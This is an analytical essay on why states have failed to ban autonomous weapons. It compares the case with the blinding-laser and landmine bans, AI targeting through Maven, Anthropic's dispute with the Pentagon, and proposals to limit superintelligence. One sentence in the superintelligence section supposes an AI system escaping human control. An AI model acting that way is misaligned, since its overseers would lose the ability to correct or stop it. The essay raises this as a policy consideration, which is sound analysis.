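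The Post relied on documents and three people familiar with the talks, and neither government answered its questions. But Austria complained on the record of "important paragraphs deleted" and of fundamental changes that a few delegations had brought at the last minute, according to the United Nations' transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Human Rights Watch still judged the text a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

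### The opponents' reasons

A week after the text was adopted, Russia told the other parties that existing law fully applies to weapons that use AI, and that it saw no convincing argument for "preventive additional restrictions or prohibitions". It regarded human control as important but wanted each state to decide what form that control should take. It also expected the weapons to have large advantages, including for compliance with humanitarian law.

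The United States had made a similar case in a 2018 working paper on the humanitarian benefits of autonomy, urging states to encourage the technology instead of stigmatising it. In 2026 the United States preferred guidelines to a treaty and held that international humanitarian law already governed the conduct of war, according to a senior diplomat quoted in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026). Russia, India and Turkey supported this view. The diplomat also said that the American position had hardened over the previous six months.

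Turkey gave the most detailed objections. It never joined Additional Protocol I, and it did not want a text on autonomous weapons to bind it to rules it had declined to accept in 1977. It denied that human control must be constant and direct at every phase of a weapon's use. It also wanted to protect its arms industry from any duty to share source code or training data.

These positions help explain the September deletions. A government that thinks existing law is enough will try to remove any requirement that goes beyond it, and the Geneva Conventions don't require a weapon to be "predictable". Tan (2026), in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, noted that the Pentagon's own directive on autonomous weapons contained provisions similar to several of those deleted, so the American objection can't be that such safeguards are unworkable. The United States seems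 to have been willing to impose rules on itself that it could later change, but unwilling to make them an obligation to other countries.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The CCW's next review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador in charge of the issue, had proposed 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years, leading to a draft protocol by 2028. Seven countries wanted to finish in 2027. A protocol is a treaty attached to the CCW, and the most recent one dates from 2003.

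Løvold (2026) traces the proposal through the week in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. A clear majority backed it at first. By Thursday evening its main parts were in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark disputed wording. On Friday the protocol became a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning the majority offered to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", which already left open whether the instrument would be binding. Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

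Løvold writes for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, but the Associated Press described the same outcome in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026). States will "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 without committing to binding rules. The talks could still produce a treaty or voluntary guidelines of the kind Washington wanted from the start, but either would need consensus.

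Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's high representative for disarmament, called the result a "significant achievement", though she conceded that it could be viewed positively or negatively. Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, said states had put the problem off for two more years, and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute complained that they had settled for a 14th year of talks.

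States now have an agreed text, definition and date, none of which they had in 2021, so Nakamitsu's reading is reasonable as a judgment of progress since then. The campaigners' reading is closer to the truth for the whole period since 2012. Docherty wanted a prohibition, and after 13 years of discussion states could not agree to put the word "prohibition" in the instructions for the next round of talks.

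### What armies did meanwhile

No major military power has passed the national ban that Docherty asked for. The United States came closest to a national policy of restraint, with Directive 3000.09 of 21 November 2012. The Pentagon issued it two days after *Losing Humanity* came out, but it can't have been a response, because a working group led by Scharre had been drafting it for some time. The directive required that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It exempted several kinds of weapon, including defensive guns like the Phalanx, and required senior officials to approve most others before development and again before fielding.

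The directive set up an approval process but did not oblige officials to refuse any weapon, so Human Rights Watch was too generous at the campaign's launch when it called the directive "the world's first moratorium" on lethal fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's revision of January 2023 kept both the process and the phrase about human judgement. In June 2026 President Trump ordered another revision within 90 days, as Tan reported, but the government had not published it by late September.

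The Pentagon is also planning an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite its work on drones. The command should begin operating by October 2027, according to DefenseScoop's "Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command" (December 2026). Voluntary restraint has lost support. More than 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed principles on military AI at a summit in Seoul in 2024, but only 35 of the 85 countries at the next summit signed the successor to those principles, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*.

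### Libya, Ukraine and the forecast

The best-known candidate for the first autonomous attack is a 2020 drone attack in Libya. A UN panel of experts reported in March 2021 that drones, including the Turkish-made Kargu-2, had "hunted down" retreating fighters loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar. The panel wrote that these weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to their operator. It did not establish that they operated this way during the attack, or that they killed anyone while doing so. The manufacturer said that a human operator chooses the Kargu's targets. The report is therefore weak evidence that the weapon chose whom to attack, though it is good evidence that an army had such a weapon on a battlefield.

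The evidence from Ukraine is somewhat better. In October 2023 the developer of a Ukrainian drone called the Saker Scout told New Scientist that the drone had attacked Russian vehicles without human oversight, on a small scale. The company said it could recognise 64 types of military object. The company has an interest in making such claims, and nobody has published independent proof of a particular strike.

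A more limited kind of autonomy is much more common there. A pilot picks a target on the screen, and the drone steers itself over the last stretch, even if the enemy jams its radio link. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that this raised the share of drones hitting their targets from 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent. Such a drone probably falls outside the UN's new definition, because a human has chosen the specific target. But enabling it to find a tank itself, rather than follow a chosen one, would mostly require changes to its software. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* already calls autonomous weapons "a battlefield reality" in Ukraine. The Associated Press was more cautious in November 2026. It reported activists' claims that drones had struck independently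 in a few cases, but said armies had not yet deployed such drones widely.

The experts cited by Human Rights Watch in 2012 expected fully autonomous weapons in 20 to 30 years, between 2032 and 2042. If the Saker's developer is right, the forecast was at least nine years too late, and if the drones in Libya chose their own targets, it was twelve years too late. The forecast looks better if it is applied to a robot that could replace an infantryman in a town full of civilians, which no army has fielded. But an army can let a machine choose targets without having such a robot. A cheap drone that can recognise a tank is useful at a front where few civilians remain and jamming cuts the pilot's link to it. Anderson and Waxman had described in 2013 how jamming creates pressure towards autonomy.

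## What the case shows about banning an AI capability in advance

In October 1995 the parties to the CCW prohibited lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used one in battle. Campaigners against autonomous weapons often cite that ban because states agreed to it in the same forum where they have discussed autonomous weapons, and under the same consensus rule. So the consensus rule can't be the whole reason autonomous weapons have been harder to ban.

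### How states banned blinding lasers

In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland proposed declaring it illegal to use laser weapons against people. The Red Cross lawyer Doswald-Beck (1996) recalled in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* that most governments thought such weapons were science fiction. The International Committee of the Red Cross then held four meetings of experts between 1989 and 1991. The experts compared blindness with other battlefield injuries, because governments that opposed regulation argued that a soldier was better off blind than dead. Most wanted a new protocol, although they disagreed about whether existing law already prohibited the weapons.

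Many governments stayed indifferent to blinding laser weapons until the weapons were nearly on sale. In spring 1995 the Chinese company Norinco advertised a portable laser at an arms fair, with a leaflet that listed injuring an enemy's eyes among the laser's main uses. The US Army was about to buy a rifle-mounted laser that could blind someone a kilometre away.

In January 1995 the United States was the only country to oppose any protocol at all. Human Rights Watch published its research on American laser programmes in May, and 51 members of Congress wrote to the Secretary of Defense in July supporting a ban. On 1 September, three weeks before the CCW's review conference, the Pentagon prohibited the use of lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently and said it would support negotiations. It ordered the army to stop the rifle laser programme on 5 October, and states adopted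 the protocol eight days later.

The ban was narrow. Armies could keep using lasers to measure distances and guide weapons, even if the lasers sometimes blinded people by accident. In 1995 Human Rights Watch suspected that the Pentagon had worded its policy to spare all its existing laser programmes, though the end of the rifle laser suggests that the policy did constrain the Pentagon somewhat. Ten states also wanted to prohibit production. Four others objected that this would require verification, which there was no time to negotiate, so the protocol covers only use and transfer.

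### Whether the precedent fits

Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* (2015) compared autonomous weapons with blinding lasers in detail. In both cases, critics appealed to the Martens Clause and feared that cheap weapons would spread to repressive governments and armed groups. The ICRC's experts had predicted that rich countries would keep their lead in blinding lasers for 20 or 30 years at most, which made it easier to persuade armies that they would be better off if nobody had the weapons. The ban did not hold back useful laser technology. Armies still use lasers to guide weapons, and surgeons use them to correct eyesight.

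In *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020), Human Rights Watch added a good argument from landmines. The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty prohibits mines that explode when a person steps on them but permits mines that a soldier sets off by remote control, so states had already drawn a legal line based on who decides when a weapon kills. With a mine, however, the difference is usually in the trigger, which an inspector can examine.

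The law professor Rebecca Crootof rejected the laser parallel in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* (2015). She combined her own study of weapons bans with one by Sean Watts and listed twelve conditions that make a ban more likely to succeed. She thought only one, pressure from civil society, clearly favoured a ban on autonomous weapons. States knew exactly what they were giving up with blinding lasers, and they could often achieve the same military aim with lasers that dazzle temporarily. Autonomous weapons can work where a human would die or react too slowly, and some were already in service.

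Human Rights Watch had conceded that autonomous weapons might revolutionise war while blinding lasers would not, and argued that this made a ban more urgent. Crootof answered that the same difference makes states less willing to agree to one. She was right, and events have mostly supported her. Her list can't be used to estimate a probability, because she did not say how much each condition matters and there are few past weapons bans to compare. Some conditions have improved since 2015, as more states want a treaty and the CCW's parties have a common definition. But armies have become more reluctant to give up the weapons, which probably matters more.

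Crootof suggested a framework convention with separate protocols on subjects such as accountability and proliferation, because states may regulate a weapon that they won't prohibit. According to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2020), China looked to the laser protocol as a model in 2020. A ban as narrow as the laser protocol could leave most military autonomy untouched.

An article in Just Security objected to the laser ban itself. The ban's supporters had argued that blindness was incurable, but treatments are improving, and the article warned that a ban on a particular technology can stay in force after the assumptions behind it stop being true. Docherty's claim that robots cannot recognise civilians is open to the same objection.

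### Treaties without the main powers

SIPRI recorded that the 1995 conference failed to complete its other main task, strengthening the CCW's rules on landmines. After another session in 1996 produced only weak restrictions, Canada invited governments that wanted a complete ban to negotiate outside the UN. These governments could decide by a two-thirds majority, and only states that supported a ban had full voting rights. They finished in 14 months and signed the Mine Ban Treaty in December 1997. China, India and Russia stayed away, and the United States took part but did not sign.

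Norway led a similar process on cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, and states adopted a treaty in 2008. China, Russia and the United States did not join that treaty either. Campaigners in both cases could point to people the weapons had maimed and to data on civilian casualties. According to World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning 'Killer Robots'*, both campaigns left the CCW after one failed effort, whereas the campaign against autonomous weapons stayed for two conference cycles. By November 2022, Docherty was calling for a different forum (Common Dreams, 2022).

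The landmine treaty greatly reduced the use, production and trade of mines, even among some states that never joined. But Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left it in December 2025, with Finland and Poland due to follow early in 2026. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) called this the largest number of exits from a humanitarian disarmament treaty. All five had joined even though Russia had not. *Legality and Reality* (Delval and Rogers, 2026) explains that they began to reconsider after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

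Casualty figures are weaker evidence about the treaty. Mines and unexploded ordnance killed or injured 6,929 people in 2025, the most in five years, and about 84 per cent were civilians, according to the Associated Press' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) attributed part of the toll to new use, production and acquisition of mines. But half of the casualties were in Myanmar and Syria, which never joined the treaty, and many of those in Syria were people returning to land mined in earlier fighting.

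A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could start with the roughly 130 states that favour binding law. No opponent could veto it, and its members could agree to stop making, buying and exporting the weapons. Human Rights Watch (2020) expected the stigma to influence states that did not join. But the treaty would not bind the United States or Russia, and it might not bind many of their allies and rivals. *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey among the states that resisted binding rules in November 2026. The withdrawals from the landmine treaty also suggest that a member with a dangerous neighbour might leave when it most wanted autonomous drones.

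### Strategy and its limits

Rosert and Sauer, who wanted the campaign to put human dignity first, also compared its strategy with those of the campaigns against blinding lasers and landmines. They found that it had built a coalition and educated diplomats much as the earlier campaigns had, but had copied parts of their strategy that did not suit autonomy. The earlier campaigns had a simple message about a recognisable injury. Autonomous weapons cause no characteristic injury that campaigners could photograph, and the phrase "killer robots" attracted attention but made the problem sound futuristic. The weapons were also harder to describe as a category, since an army can add autonomy to almost any weapon.

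They recommended a duty to keep weapons under human control instead of a ban on a type of weapon. They also advised campaigners to press the CCW to vote by majority, which its treaty permits, before trying another forum. In 2020, only 30 of the CCW's parties supported a ban, and no influential government was leading the effort as Canada had on landmines.

The campaign has since moved much closer to their advice on substance, and support for a treaty has grown, but the United States and Russia still do not support one. This suggests that a better message from the start would not have been enough. The CCW still decides by consensus, so the advice about voting remains untested.

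The military value of autonomy is probably the largest obstacle to a ban. The United States could accept the ban on blinding lasers in 1995 because it kept the lasers it needed most. Militaries have no equally good substitute for a drone that can find its target after jamming has cut its radio link. Under the consensus rule, a few states that want to keep the weapon can block a ban, as the United States could have done in 1995 if the Pentagon had not changed its mind.

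Inspection is difficult because autonomy depends mostly on software. A state can count and destroy its landmines, and doctors can recognise laser injuries. But two drones that look identical may differ only in whether an operator has to approve the target, and the wreckage of one may not show whether it needed approval. Even an inspector who reads the software can't be sure that the army won't install another version the next day.

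Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, both members of ICRAC, proposed a partial solution in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013). An army would record what the operator saw and ordered in each attack and deposit a digital fingerprint of the record with an inspection agency. If another state later questioned the attack, inspectors could obtain the record and use the fingerprint to check that nobody had altered it. This would make it harder to invent a human decision afterwards, but it would not show that the operator had understood the attack. Governments would also have to let outsiders see sensitive military records.

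### Targets that AI proposes

An army can rely heavily on AI without letting a machine fire. The Pentagon's Maven began in 2017 as a project to find objects in drone video. The current system, which uses Palantir software, combines several kinds of intelligence and proposes targets, but a person decides whether to attack. Newsweek reported in "How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI" (November 2026) that Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours in the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026.

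That is one target about every 86 seconds, but each approval may have taken longer, because many officers can work in parallel and planners may have chosen some targets before the war. To judge whether human control was meaningful, an investigator would need to know how long reviewers had for each target, what they could check and how often they rejected a proposal.

Maven seems to fall outside the CCW's definition of an autonomous weapon, because a human operator intervenes before the attack. It also falls outside Docherty's formal definition, though her broader recommendation might apply, as with Iron Dome, if officers approved the proposals without properly considering them.

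Human Rights Watch's 2020 proposal deals with this better. It includes a general duty to keep meaningful human control over "the use of force", so that the treaty would "cover algorithmic decision-making throughout the targeting process". This rule would apply to Maven, but states would have to specify how much time and information a reviewer needs. A fixed minimum of five minutes per target, for example, would be easy to check, but it might be too long for an incoming missile and too short for a building in a city.

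One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. According to Newsweek, press reports citing American officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, and the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault ("Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery", Outlook India, September 2026). If outdated intelligence was the main cause, requiring a person to approve the strike would have helped only if that person could have discovered the error. Armies made such mistakes before they had AI. In 1999, American bombers hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after intelligence officers using outdated maps mistook it for a Yugoslav military agency.

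Additional Protocol I already requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target. A rule for systems like Maven could make that duty more specific, for example by requiring a reviewer to check the date of the intelligence and consult a second source. American and Russian diplomats deleted a requirement for human review from the CCW's text. That requirement would have affected more of today's warfare than a ban on weapons that act entirely alone.

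### Limits on advanced AI

Some of the people who campaigned against autonomous weapons now want limits on AI in general. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter against autonomous weapons in 2015. In October 2025 it organised the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called for a prohibition on developing AI that would outperform humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until there was strong public support for building such AI and broad scientific consensus that it could be built safely.

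A month earlier, more than 200 prominent people had signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which asked governments to agree on prohibitions by the end of 2026. Guterres had set the same deadline for a treaty on autonomous weapons. The call's organisers listed autonomous weapons among their examples of possible red lines, alongside AI control of nuclear weapons and AI systems that copy themselves without permission.

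A ban on superintelligence would face several of the same obstacles. Superintelligence is at least as hard to define as autonomy, and companies may approach it through many useful improvements, none of which is obviously the one to prohibit. Governments would also give up more, since they would forgo economic and scientific benefits as well as military ones. Any agreement would need to include the United States and China, because the ban would fail if one country built superintelligence. The Ottawa treaty, by contrast, protected some civilians from landmines even though Russia stayed out.

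Advanced AI is easier to control than autonomous weapons in one important respect, because the most capable models come from a small number of companies with large data centres full of specialised chips. The 2015 letter warned that autonomous weapons would need no costly or scarce raw materials and would become the "Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". Inspectors can find a data centre much more easily than a change to a drone's software.

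Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt to superintelligence, based a draft treaty on this difference. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would prohibit the largest training runs and place all but small clusters of AI chips under monitoring. It would also restrict some research, because better algorithms let developers get the same result with less computing power. Enforcing the research restrictions would involve much of the same difficulty as banning autonomous weapons, since inspectors would have to look for ideas and code as well as buildings.

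Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang were more sceptical in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), doubting that rivals would keep to a moratorium without reliable verification. They expected states to deter each other by threatening to sabotage dangerous AI projects. Their argument and MIRI's draft both draw on experience with nuclear weapons, which are in some ways closer to advanced AI than killer robots are, because both depend on scarce materials and are dominated by a few states. But a thief could copy a trained model over the internet, which is impossible with enriched uranium.

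A ban on superintelligent AI might also be easier to agree on because of the danger to the developer's own side. A working autonomous weapon mainly endangers the enemy and nearby civilians, so its owner can still gain from it. A superintelligent system that escaped human control would also endanger the country that built it. A government that believed this would have a selfish reason to stop. But many officials and developers don't believe it, or think the greater danger is that a rival will build one first. There may be no limited accident that settles the disagreement in time.

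The ban on blinding lasers is a much better precedent for a narrow limit than for a general prohibition. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement was not binding and included no inspections, but neither country had to give up much that it wanted.

### Limits set by a company

A company can restrict the military use of its AI without waiting for a treaty. In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use models from Anthropic, an American AI developer, for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on excluding fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a public statement that February that current models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets without human involvement, but he thought such weapons might eventually be important for national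 defence.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded by declaring Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that threatened its business with military contractors. Anthropic challenged the decision in court, and OpenAI quickly announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. Anthropic set a limit far faster than the CCW could, but the limit covered only its own models, and the government could punish the company and turn to a competitor.

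The exception for fully autonomous weapons also did not cover Maven, which reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude during the Iran war. Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision. He also said he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike (The Next Web, "Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...", June 2026). A supplier that cannot see how an army uses its model has much the same difficulty checking compliance as a treaty inspector. Amodei objected to fully autonomous weapons on grounds of reliability, so Anthropic may have less reason to keep the exception as its models improve.
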